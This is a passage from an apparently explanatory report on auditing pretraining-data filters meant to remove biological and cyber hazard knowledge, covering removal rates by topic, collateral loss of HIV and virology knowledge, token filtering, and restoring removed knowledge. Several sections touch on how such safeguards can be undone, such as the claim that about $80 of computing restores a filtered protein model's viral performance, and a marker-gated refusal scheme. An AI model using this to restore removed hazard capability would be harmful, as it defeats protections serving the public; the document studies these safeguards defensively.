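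The hazardous documents a filter misses may also cluster in one part of a subject, so a filter could catch 95% of all hazardous documents and still miss nearly everything on one method. Glarou and Jaggi, who filtered out medical text, list missed subdomains among the effects they did not investigate.

### Removal rates by topic

Precision doesn't show which legitimate subjects the filter damaged. To find out, the auditor has to list adjacent topics, such as HIV care, vaccines, antibiotic resistance, outbreak news and defensive security, and measure the removal rate for each. Dividing a topic's rate by the overall removal rate gives its relative rate. The logarithm of the relative rate is the pointwise mutual information, which Dodge and colleagues calculated for identity terms.

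The auditor should choose the list of topics before looking at any results. Otherwise, a critic could pick the few topics, among hundreds, that will have high rates by chance, and a developer could pick topics with low rates.

An auditor who finds the documents on a topic by searching for blocklisted words guarantees a high removal rate. Taking pages from a list of HIV charities' websites or vaccine journals would be fairer, though it would miss pages published elsewhere. Almost every page on topics such as HIV care is legitimate, so the removal rate for each topic is close to its false-positive rate. The C4 audit could not calculate that rate for pages about gay people.

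*Follow the Gradient* (2026), a paper on finding training data that makes models less safe, uses relative rates in a similar way. In one collection of coding exercises, its method removed documents that discussed high-level architecture at 1.75 times the average rate, and documents that contained runnable code at 0.89 times. The paper analyses each collection separately. Separate analysis also matters for hazard filters, because a topic that appears mainly in research papers will have a high overall removal rate if the filter removes many research papers regardless of topic.

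A fixed list of topics leaves out any that nobody thought of, and few people would have thought of basketball. So the same paper also compares how often each word or pair of words occurs in removed and kept documents. It then ranks the words and pairs by how strongly they distinguish the two groups, adjusting for words that are common everywhere. An auditor could use this ranking to find unexpected losses, then check them on documents not used in the search.

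Someone with access to the filter but not the corpus can test the filter on text known to be legitimate. *Anti-AI in the Wild* did this with 2,000 pages of technical documentation from seven open-source projects, matched for length with its test material. Clinic leaflets or security advisories would serve the same purpose for a hazard filter.

### A worked example

All the counts in this example are invented. A filter screens ten million documents. Its blocklist flags 500,000, the classifier clears 300,000 of those, and the filter removes the remaining 200,000, or 2% of the corpus. Experts then label 400 of the removed documents:

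| Source | Total documents | Removed | Read | Hazardous | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 160 | 64 | 40% |
| Web pages | 8,000,000 | 80,000 | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| Forum posts | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |

Papers make up 50% of the discard, web pages 40% and forum posts 10%, so the overall precision is

(0.5 × 40%) + (0.4 × 10%) + (0.1 × 2.5%) ≈ 24%

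The margin of error is about four percentage points. The sample contains a larger share of forum posts than the full set of discarded documents does, so dividing the 82 hazardous documents by 400 gives a figure that is too low, 20.5%. By the weighted estimate, the filter removed about 48,500 hazardous documents and 151,500 legitimate ones.

To look for misses, the experts read 300 of the 300,000 documents that the classifier cleared and find six hazardous ones, which implies about 6,000 in that group. They also read 1,000 of the 9.5 million documents that the blocklist never flagged and find none, but up to 0.3% of that group, or 28,500 documents, could still be hazardous. Recall is therefore about 89% if no unflagged documents are hazardous, but only 58% if 28,500 are. The experts would have to read many more unflagged documents to narrow this range.

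The auditor then calculates removal rates for the topics chosen in advance:

| Topic | Total documents | Removed | Removal rate | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV care | 12,000 | 1,440 | 12% | 6 |
| Vaccines | 40,000 | 6,000 | 15% | 7.5 |
| Antibiotic resistance | 9,000 | 1,980 | 22% | 11 |
| Outbreak news | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 2.5 |
| Defensive security | 30,000 | 450 | 1.5% | 0.75 |

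Antibiotic resistance has the highest removal rate, although outbreak news lost more documents. Removal rates can also differ by source within a topic. Suppose the HIV documents consist of 10,000 web pages, of which the filter removed 240, and 2,000 papers, of which it removed 1,200. The filter then removed 2.4% of the web pages and 60% of the papers, or 12% of the documents overall. A developer who saw only the overall rate might conclude that the model would still learn plenty about HIV care, even though the filter removed most of the clinical research.

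### How an audit can mislead

Experts will disagree about dual-use text. In the study of biology abstracts, annotators disagreed 43 times and settled 24 of those cases by rereading. Of the 19 that went to a third author, 18 involved a catch-all category for other biology. Deciding whether a paper is hazardous is presumably harder than deciding which branch of biology it belongs to. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that any boundary for dual-use knowledge leaves grey areas. They did not try to resolve those areas, and used WMDP's biology questions as their target.

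Simple agreement rates can hide the problem. If two experts each called a random 10% of documents hazardous, they would agree 82% of the time, mostly because both chose "legitimate". An agreement rate of 85% would be only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Here kappa is (85 − 82) / (100 − 82), or about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement.

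If experts agree that 15% of the discarded documents are hazardous and are divided on another 20%, the auditor should report a precision between 15% and 35%. Reading more documents would not narrow that range. It may help to ask the experts separately how useful a document would be to an attacker and how much legitimate users would lose without it. Two security experts might give similar answers to both questions about a vulnerability report and still disagree about removing it, because they weigh the two considerations differently.

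The sample can also miss rare topics. Suppose the invented corpus contains 300 papers on a rare tropical disease and the filter removes 290 of them. These would be 0.29% of the removed papers, so the 160 papers in the sample would have a 63% chance of including none of them. The overall removal rate wouldn't reveal the loss either, because 290 documents are about 0.003% of the corpus. C4's average removal rate similarly didn't show the loss of African American English.

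The auditor can deal with this by computing removal rates for thousands of narrow topics across the whole corpus, which needs no human reading. A clustering algorithm could group the unfiltered documents, and the auditor could then list every group that lost more than half its members. Someone would then have to read a few documents from each listed group, because some small groups would make the list by chance or for good reason. The groups also need to be small. Dodge and colleagues sorted their sample of removed pages into 50 clusters, each representing about 600,000 removed pages on average. A subject that lost 3,000 pages would have contributed about ten documents to the sample, too few to form a cluster of its own.

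### Auditing the biology filter from outside

Outsiders could carry out much of this audit on O'Brien and colleagues' filter. The team withheld the documents it removed, but it published both training corpora unfiltered, with 410 million documents from the main stage of training and 89 million from the final one. Their paper also links to the filtering code.

The strong filter is the easiest to audit because it only matches strings. Anyone with its list of 6,178 terms could search the published corpora and recover the discarded documents, about 34.5 million from the main stage and 8.3 million from the final one. The search runs on ordinary processors and is easy to divide among many machines. An auditor without the list could generate a new one using the prompts printed in the paper, but the language model would probably produce somewhat different terms.

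The weak filter would take more work to audit because the published collection of models and data doesn't include its classifier. An auditor might have to train a new one. The paper gives the training settings and the threshold, but the auditor would also need WMDP's restricted biology papers and new labels for about 75,000 web pages. The threshold is only 0.0105, so small differences between the new classifier and the original could change which documents the filter removes. As a basic test, the auditor could check that the new filter removes all twelve printed documents. Running the original two-step filter took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

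As of early December 2026, no outsider appears to have published an audit of the documents this filter discarded. EleutherAI, the research group that released the models, invites outsiders to test how well the models resist tampering. Those tests check whether an attacker can restore hazardous knowledge, and would not detect missing research on Crohn's disease.

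## Testing what the trained model no longer knows

A filter can discard a lot of legitimate text and still leave the model about as knowledgeable as before, because most facts appear in more than one document. To use invented numbers, suppose a filter has a 60% chance of removing each paper on some disease, independently of the others. A fact that only one paper reports then has a 60% chance of vanishing from the corpus, while the chance for a fact that ten papers report is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

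This calculation is probably too optimistic. If nobody can state a fact without using a blocklisted term, the filter will tend to remove every document that states it. A fact may also have to appear several times in the training data before a model learns it. If the model needed five of the ten papers, the chance that at least five survived would be 37%. Rare technical facts are therefore the most likely to be lost, and a developer has to test the trained model to find out which ones are missing.

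### The biology-filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same corpus. They trained every model on 550 billion tokens, so they used some documents in the filtered versions twice.

A model can answer many of WMDP's biology questions correctly without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when they saw only the answer options. The team therefore used two stricter versions. One leaves out those 405 questions. The other presents each question without listing the options and compares how likely the model finds each answer. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

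The general tests were MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects; PIQA, which tests physical common sense; LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage; and HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene. As before, the strong filter uses only the blocklist, and the weak and extra weak filters use both the blocklist and the classifier.

| Filter | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
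|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Extra weak | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 55.3% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |

The strong filter reduced the model to chance when the answer options were hidden, but on multiple choice it removed only 42% of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. The weak filter had about the same effect on both tests, and the differences between the filters are within sampling error.

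The filtered models could have scored badly because the filter had removed exam-style text and left them with less training on that format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by giving the unfiltered and weak-filter models extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points on the WMDP questions, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

The figures for the extra weak filter come from the model card for EleutherAI's unfiltered baseline, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. That filter removed a ninth to a fifth as many documents as the strong filter, depending on the stage of training, but achieved 61% of the strong filter's reduction in the average of the two WMDP scores. Much of what the strong filter removed would apparently have taught the model little about the target, which fits the low precision that its removal rate implies.

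#### Whether general knowledge fell

With the strong filter, the MMLU score fell by 1.7 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap that large. But two training runs can also differ by chance, and such differences appear to be at least as large as the filter's effect. The paper gives the unfiltered model's MMLU score as 44.9% in one table and 45.7% in another, without explaining why. EleutherAI reports that before the final stage of training, the unfiltered model scored 42.8%, the blocklist model 43.5%, and the model trained with the two-step filter (blocklist and classifier) 41.0%. The two-step filter removes only documents that the blocklist also removes, so if removal were lowering the scores, the blocklist model should have scored lowest.

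The weak-filter model averaged 57.9% on the four general tests, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model. Nearly all of that lead comes from a seven-point gain on LAMBADA. However, the final stage of training had already lowered the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score from 63% to 47%, and the paper gives a second figure of 52% for the same model. Because LAMBADA scores vary this much for reasons other than filtering, the gain is weak evidence that filtering improved anything.

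The blocklist removed more than 8% of the documents, most of them probably legitimate, but the general results show no large damage to the model's average knowledge.

### The subjects without a score

O'Brien and colleagues didn't report how the filtered models do on virology, which a virologist would want to know. They took two subsets from MMLU. One contains the 53 subjects furthest from the filter's target, and the other contains high-school and college biology, which represents harmless biology the model should keep. They left virology and medical genetics out of both because those subjects overlap heavily with WMDP.

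The exclusion makes sense because the team wanted a clean measure of knowledge worth keeping, and a low virology score could mean that the filter had worked, that it had done collateral damage, or both. But the exclusion also leaves no separate score for the legitimate knowledge closest to what the filter targets. The team worded their conclusion carefully, reporting "no apparent net degradation of non-bio capabilities".

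The overall MMLU score would barely reflect a loss of knowledge in virology and medical genetics. These subjects have 166 and 100 questions, together about 2% of the exam. If the strong filter had reduced the model's accuracy on both from 45% to chance, the overall score would have fallen by only about 0.4 points.

O'Brien and colleagues show the result for high-school and college biology only as bars in a chart, without printed values, in both the original paper and the conference version. The chart's caption describes the effects on general capabilities as minor. That is reassuring, but a filter was unlikely to do much damage to a model's knowledge of school biology. Thousands of textbooks, revision guides and encyclopaedia pages explain how cells divide, and few of them need two terms from a list of specialised virology vocabulary.

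The multiple-choice format may also hide some losses. On WMDP, the strong-filter model kept more than half of its margin over chance when the answer options were included, but none of it when they were left out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. They removed the easily guessed questions from WMDP but not from MMLU, so these tricks could be keeping a model's MMLU biology scores up even if it has lost some biology knowledge.

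A model that has lost facts may still be able to use them when a user supplies them. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A researcher might therefore notice little difference when attaching a paper, but a large one when asking the model to recall which earlier studies bear on a result.

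### Anthropic's test

Chen and colleagues did test knowledge close to their target. Besides prose, code, mathematics and MMLU as a whole, they scored their models separately on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, which they expected an over-aggressive filter to damage first. They reported each multiple-choice result as the share of the margin over chance that survived filtering:

score = (accuracy with filter − chance) / (accuracy without filter − chance)

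The filter lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP questions by 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. Chance is 25%, so the model's margin above chance shrank by 33%, from 8.7 points to 5.8.

Aggressive filter settings lowered chemistry and biology scores most, but at the chosen threshold the team found no significant drop on any test of harmless knowledge. Mathematics scores were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others.

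The team compared several thresholds and picked one that looked good, which tends to overstate the result. If two thresholds do equal damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the team is more likely to choose the one that happens to score better on a particular set of questions. Scoring the chosen model on new questions would remove this bias, but the post doesn't describe such a check.

The test questions also came from the same two sources, MMLU science and WMDP, as the synthetic documents the team used to evaluate its classifiers. The comparison shows that the filter can separate those two bodies of knowledge. It is much weaker evidence of how the filter affects knowledge of vaccine design or chemical safety, which fall between the two.

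The unfiltered model also had little knowledge of the hazardous subject, since it scored only 8.7 points above chance. The post calls it medium-sized and gives no parameter count. A larger model would have more specialised knowledge to lose, both hazardous and legitimate, and experiments on proteins suggest that the losses grow with model size.

### Protein models trained without viruses

The most detailed evidence on what a hazard filter damages comes from models that process proteins instead of text. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as an ordinary language model learns to predict words. Biologists use such models for tasks such as predicting which mutations will stop a protein from working. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026)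 trained 23 of these models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which published the study in October.

Some developers already filter the training data of biological models this way. ESM3-open, another protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. The filtering made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and only slightly worse for other proteins. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes such as plants and animals. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter.

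Their own study has unfiltered models for comparison. The training corpus held about 49.5 million protein sequences. The narrowest filter removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the corpus, and a wider one removed all viral proteins, 0.88%. These filters used the species recorded for each protein instead of a classifier, so they were very unlikely to remove a harmless non-viral protein by mistake. Any harm to legitimate research therefore came from the choice of which proteins to remove.

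#### Little damage outside the target

Maiwald and colleagues measured loss in nats, which use natural logarithms. A rise of x nats divides the typical probability that the model gives to the correct amino acid by eˣ. With all viral proteins removed, loss on non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size, which changes that probability by at most about 0.8%. Loss on viral proteins rose by 0.173 nats in the largest model, which lowers the probability by 16%.

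The broadest filter did little damage on average, even though most of what it removed was not viral. It removed every viral protein and any protein that closely resembled one, 2.36 million sequences in all. About 1.93 million of those were not viral, so its precision as a filter for viral proteins was 18%. Average loss on non-viral proteins still stayed within 0.006 nats of the unfiltered model's.

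The average loss could hide worse performance on the look-alikes, which made up about 3.9% of the unfiltered corpus. If they made up the same share of the test sample, and their loss rose by 0.1 nats while everything else stayed the same, the average would rise by only 0.004 nats.

#### Where the damage fell

Removing all viral proteins did very different amounts of damage to different viruses. These are the results for the 650-million-parameter model:

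| Proteins from | Rise in loss (nats) | Share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified viruses | 0.029 | 6.5% |
| Other viruses from families not known to infect humans | 0.027 | 6.2% |
| Human-infecting families, outside the list of pathogens of concern | 0.361 | 81.6% |
| Pathogens of concern, except influenza A | 0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 0.008 | 0.3% |

The pathogens of concern are viruses on international export-control lists or the US government's lists of dangerous agents. A developer who removed viral data to keep a model from helping with these would have damaged its knowledge of unlisted human viruses five times as much, per protein, as its knowledge of the listed ones.

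Most of that damage was to one family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. In the 3-billion-parameter model, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in loss among families with at least 20 test sequences, but they made up only 3% of the viral sequences that the filter removed. The 77.5% partly reflects the test set, in which 18% of the viral sequences were from retroviruses. A test set with the same mix as the removed sequences would give retroviruses a smaller share, though still far more than 3%.

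Laboratory data show the same pattern. Maiwald and colleagues compared the models' predictions with the measured effects of many mutations, using a rank correlation (1 means the model puts the mutations in exactly the right order). For the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.34 on six experiments with retroviruses and by 0.02 on nine with influenza's family. Retroviruses were the only family for which the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The drop was nearly as large, at 0.29, for the family that includes dengue and Zika, but that figure is based on three experiments.

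The paper's explanation is that filtering does the most damage to a model's knowledge of the subjects it would otherwise have learned best. The largest unfiltered model predicted retroviruses best, with a loss of 1.05 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 35% for the correct amino acid. Its loss on the next-best family was 1.64 nats, or 19%. Across 30 families, filtering tended to do more damage where the unfiltered model had predicted better, but the correlation had a magnitude of only about 0.5, so other factors must matter too.

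The same reasoning may explain the influenza result. If the unfiltered model had learned little from influenza proteins, removing them would change little, and the filter could not have made the model much safer on influenza. The filter harmed HIV research whether or not this explanation is right.

If this pattern holds for text, a hazard filter should do the most damage on topics with a large legitimate literature that a model would otherwise have learned well. HIV is again an obvious candidate. But the loss would probably be smaller for text than for protein data. In the 650-million-parameter models, removing some viral families had little effect on the remaining families, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that the models relied on data from each family to learn it. A language model trained without the research papers on HIV can still learn about it from clinic leaflets, news reports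 and patients' accounts, which have no equivalent in a protein database.

#### Larger models lost more

Removing all viral proteins from the training data raised loss on viral proteins by 0.006 nats in the smallest model, 0.074 in the 150-million-parameter model and 0.173 in the largest. The filtered models also improved with size, but the unfiltered ones improved more. The gap was still widening when training stopped, after less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2 models were trained for. Tests on small or briefly trained models can therefore understate both how well a filter works and how much harm it does at full scale.

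Maiwald and colleagues estimate that restoring the largest model's lost performance takes about $80 of computing, which is discouraging for anyone who relies on the filter to stop a capable attacker. A virology laboratory with the right data could also restore that performance, though in the 650-million-parameter models the repair damaged non-viral performance slightly more than the filter had.

Chance differences between runs could affect the study's comparisons, because the team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. The team measured how well models predict proteins, but no accepted method converts that into a level of biological risk.

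### A test plan for adjacent knowledge

A developer could both score nearby subjects separately, as Chen and colleagues did, and break the results down by subfield, as in the protein study, with most of the work done before the filter runs.

#### Choosing the tests first

The developer should list the adjacent subjects and collect questions on them before seeing what the filter removes. If the test covers the same topics as the audit of discarded documents, such as HIV care, vaccines, antibiotic resistance and outbreak news, the developer can compare the share of documents removed from each topic with how much knowledge of it the model lost. A topic that lost 15% of its documents with no drop in the model's accuracy is less worrying than one that lost 5% of its documents and a tenth of the model's accuracy.

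Virology should stay in the test even though it overlaps with what the filter is meant to remove. Virologists could mark which of MMLU's 166 virology questions test knowledge the filter targets. They should do this without seeing either model's answers. The remaining questions would measure collateral damage.

The developer should then clean the questions as O'Brien and colleagues cleaned WMDP, by discarding those that models can answer from the options alone and scoring the rest both with and without the options. A developer who plans to choose among several thresholds should hold back half of the questions until the choice is final.

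Testing a cyber filter would require practical tasks as well as questions, because a model could recall the relevant facts but be unable to find the fault in a configuration file or recognise a malicious script.

#### Paired models

The filtered and unfiltered models should have the same size, the same number of training tokens and, as far as possible, the same documents in the same order. A third model, trained after removing an equal number of documents at random, would show how much of any change comes from the particular documents the filter removed.

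Repeating each run would show how much scores vary by chance, but large runs are expensive. One run took O'Brien and colleagues about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and their computing contract for the project came to $476,000. Repeating only the final stage of training, which used a tenth as many tokens as the main stage, would cost less but capture only part of the variation. Each repeat would start from the same saved model and use the documents in a different order. Small models would cost even less to train, but the protein results suggest training several sizes to check whether the loss grows with model size.

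#### Results by subfield

A model's average biology score could stay level while its virology score fell, just as the average loss of a toxicity-filtered model hid higher losses on text about some groups. Each subject on the list therefore needs its own score, but testing many subjects raises the risk of false alarms. If a filter did no damage and the developer tested ten subjects at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. To reduce that risk, the developer can name two or three main subjects in advance or apply a stricter significance level to every subject on the list.

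#### The smallest loss the test could detect

"No significant drop" means little unless the reader knows how large a drop the test could have revealed. Suppose both models answer the same n questions, and let d be the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right. The smallest true loss that the test has an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, is about

2.8 × √(d / n)

If d is 30%, which is an assumption, the results are:

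| Test | Questions | Smallest detectable loss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU medical genetics | 100 | 15 points |
| MMLU virology | 166 | 12 points |
| MMLU high-school and college biology | 454 | 7 points |
| A new test | 1,000 | 5 points |
| A larger new test | 2,600 | 3 points |

A model that scores 45% on virology is 20 points above chance, and 12 points is 60% of that margin. Even if O'Brien and colleagues had reported the virology score, they could have missed the loss of half of the model's virology knowledge.

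Adding questions to the exam doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, comparing one run of each model can't reliably detect a true loss smaller than about four points. With four runs of each, the limit falls to about two points.

Measuring loss on unseen documents is more sensitive than an exam, because every word provides some evidence. A developer could hold back a few thousand vaccine papers and clinic leaflets from training, then compare how well models trained with and without the filter predict them. Loss also reflects style and formatting, and a model might predict a paper's standard phrases well but its findings badly, so loss is best used alongside exam questions.

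To claim that a filter did no meaningful harm, a developer needs an equivalence test, which requires the data to rule out any difference larger than a margin set in advance. An ordinary test can fail to find a difference just because the sample is too small. Maiwald and colleagues used an equivalence test for non-viral proteins, with a margin of 0.02 nats and 3,000 test sequences. For an exam, the developer might set the margin at three points and claim success only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that. The 454 questions on high-school and college biology are too few for this. If exactly one of the two models answered correctly on 30% of them, the interval would extend about five points either side of the result, so even identical scores would not rule out a five-point loss.

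## Narrowing a filter and restoring what it took

If tests show that a filter has damaged a model's adjacent knowledge, the developer can narrow the filter and retrain, or keep the filter and restore the missing knowledge for the people who need it. Raising the threshold or adding a second-stage classifier narrows a filter by letting it keep more whole documents. Rathi and Radford instead tried removing only the unwanted words from a page.

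### Removing tokens instead of documents

They chose to remove medicine and keep biology, a related subject, because the models they could afford to train were too small to show much dangerous capability even without filtering. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

Rathi and Radford found medical tokens in about 77% of the documents in such a collection. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter would therefore remove about one non-medical token for every medical one, even if it classified every document correctly. A token filter avoids much of that waste. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter discarded the whole page about a cancelled basketball tournament, whereas a token filter would presumably remove only its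 few words about COVID-19.

A filter can drop a token in two ways. In loss masking, the model still reads the flagged token as context for later words, but training ignores how well the model predicted it. This keeps the text coherent, but the model may still learn something about the flagged words from reading them. Removal prevents this by also replacing the token with a placeholder, but that leaves gaps in the text.

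Rathi and Radford compared token filters with document filters by training 521-million-parameter models on corpora from which the filters had removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured the models' loss on medical articles and biology preprints. For the same increase in loss on medical articles, token filters increased loss on biology preprints less than document filters did.

They express the strength of a filter as a compute slowdown:

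compute slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown on medical text was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. This means the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. If developers scale model and data together in the usual way, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so the slowdowns correspond to unfiltered models of about 22 million and 330 million parameters. The smallest model the paper gives for these experiments has 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending a trend line and is less certain than the 30-fold figure.

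The filtered models also scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and did not change scores in other subjects. The token-filtered models rarely gave correct free-form answers to common health questions, and few of their answers acknowledged a lack of knowledge. One model trained with masking attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

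These results are encouraging for narrowing a hazard filter, but the experiment's boundary was easier to draw than the one a hazard filter needs. Rathi and Radford counted virology and immunology as medicine, so their filter could remove all of both. A hazard filter has to divide virology itself, keeping the vaccine research and removing a small part of the rest. Rathi and Radford also removed medical documents, and then stray medical tokens, from the biology test set. This made the measurement cleaner but excluded the passages where medicine and biology overlap, where a researcher would most likely notice a loss.

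Token filtering also fixes only one kind of mistake, the removal of harmless text around a flagged passage. If the classifier wrongly treats all virology as hazardous, a token filter will still cut the central sentences out of a vaccine paper.

### What happens when the labels are poor

Nobody has a large collection of text with a hazard label on every word. Rathi and Radford made their medical labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This let them catch a phrase such as "insert the catheter" as well as the word "catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these labels, and its predictions matched them 89% of the time.

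To test how much accuracy matters, researchers flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random and trained models on the results. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, while each further increase had a smaller effect. Lowering the filter's threshold can partly compensate, but it also removes more legitimate text.

Random flips are a lenient test of how a filter affects legitimate text, because they spread false positives across every subject, while a real hazard classifier would concentrate them in a few.

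A token classifier trained on labels for whole documents or sentences did only slightly worse than one trained on labels for tokens. A large token classifier trained on labels from a much smaller one also became more accurate than the smaller one, whereas document classifiers trained this way became less accurate. A developer with only document labels, such as those supplied with WMDP, could therefore try building a token filter from them, though the gaps in those labels would remain.

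The document classifier had a higher F1 score on web text than the token classifier, 0.94 against 0.89, but was the worse filter. The two scores measure different things, because a document classifier is scored on whole pages, and flagging a page counts as fully correct even when half of it is harmless.

### Whether a model must know a hazard to refuse it

Heavy toxicity filtering made models worse at recognising abuse, so a model with no knowledge of a hazard might be unable to learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary requests normally, then giving them new questions of both kinds.

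The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and did not refuse notably more ordinary requests. This counts against the worry, at least for a subject as broad as medicine. But the result depended on the kind of filter. The model trained with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, and both of the best-documented hazard filters also remove whole documents.

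The test also measured a simpler behavior than most developers want, because the model was supposed to refuse every medical question. It would be harder for a filtered model to refuse some questions about viruses and answer others. In a separate test on the smallest models, token filtering made it harder to tell neurology papers from papers on infectious disease.

### Spillover into neighbouring subjects

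A filter that removed no legitimate documents could still weaken a model's knowledge of related subjects, because text on one subject helps a model learn another. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia without the articles labelled as biology, which held about 4% of the tokens. Loss rose on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, even though every article on those subjects stayed in the corpus. Loss fell slightly on general subjects such as history and geography, because the model spent more of its training on them.

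No audit of discarded documents would reveal this kind of loss. The loss also limits how much a more precise filter can help, because even perfect labels would not prevent it.

Shilov and colleagues tested an alternative that confines the unwanted knowledge to a small part of the network. Only that part changes when the model trains on a biology article, and the developer sets that part to zero after training. The resulting model was worse at biology than one trained on filtered text. On neighbouring subjects, it lost more than a model trained with a filter that removed only biology articles, but less than one trained with a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. The method slowed learning of general knowledge by about 5% or 6%.

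Confinement also works when some labels are missing, because unlabelled articles on the subject still tend to change mostly the part of the model set aside for it. A developer could label only the most clearly hazardous documents and leave doubtful vaccine papers in ordinary training, whereas a filter would have to keep or discard each one.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With the modules switched off, an 800-million-parameter model did nearly as well on general text as one trained on everything. Switching on one module restored the model's ability in that subject but not in the others. The four subjects have little in common, and the team did not separately measure the rest of biology, so the experiment provides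 little evidence about spillover between related fields, such as from virology into immunology. They acknowledge that when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap substantially, there may be no method that can separate them cleanly. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks.

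Glarou and Jaggi do report spillover from medicine into biology, a closely related field. Their method, DETER, filters out medical documents and then, at regular intervals during training, uses some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much less likely the correct answers to medical and biology questions were under each model than under an unfiltered one. The table below gives results for models with about a billion parameters, and its last column divides the biology figure by the medical one.

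| Method | Rise in loss, medical answers | Rise in loss, biology answers | Biology rise per unit of medical rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Token removal | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.33 |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

DETER did the most damage to medicine but only a little more damage to biology than document filtering. Relative to its damage to medicine, token removal damaged biology about as much as document filtering did. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared the two methods across many thresholds and at equal medical loss, whereas the table has one setting for each. But it suggests that the advantage of token filtering may be smaller when measured by exam answers.

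The results depend a good deal on the measure used. In Glarou and Jaggi's smaller experiments, document filtering raised loss on running text 1.3 to 1.4 times as much for biology abstracts, the neighbouring subject, as for medical articles, the target.

### Giving removed knowledge back

If narrowing the filter isn't enough, the developer can try to restore what it removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well when given the relevant abstracts, so they suggest that a company hosting its own model could connect it to databases of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only. A vetted virologist would then get answers based on papers that the filter had removed.

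Their test was easy, since they had asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand. A database also helps only if the search finds the right paper. It is unclear how well a model trained with token removal would interpret a supplied paper, because its training data lacked most of the field's vocabulary.

A developer could instead offer two models, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for approved users. Rathi and Radford think this wouldn't require training both from scratch. When they left the first 40% of training unfiltered, the filter became about ten times less effective, so most of its effect comes from the early stages. They conclude that a developer could filter from the start and add the dual-use text back later at reasonable cost. Shilov and colleagues are more doubtful, and cite evidence that a model may learn less from text added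 after pretraining than from the same text during it. Their own method produces both versions in one training run, because the developer can keep a copy of the model from before the deletion. Roland and colleagues' modules allow more than two versions, so a company could switch on virology for one laboratory and cybersecurity for another. They estimate that five such versions would cost a fifth as much as training five filtered models.

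*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes leaving the knowledge in the model and training the model to refuse hazardous questions unless the company's own software has inserted a special marker. Nothing then needs to be restored, but the protection depends on the company keeping control of the marker.

Under all of these arrangements, someone must decide who counts as trusted. A university laboratory can probably pass that check. A patient with hepatitis B, a nurse in a rural clinic or a journalist covering an outbreak may have no credentials, and a filter can remove text they need too. In this respect they are in much the same position as the gay readers whose pages C4's blocklist removed.

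### The cheaper the remedy, the weaker the filter
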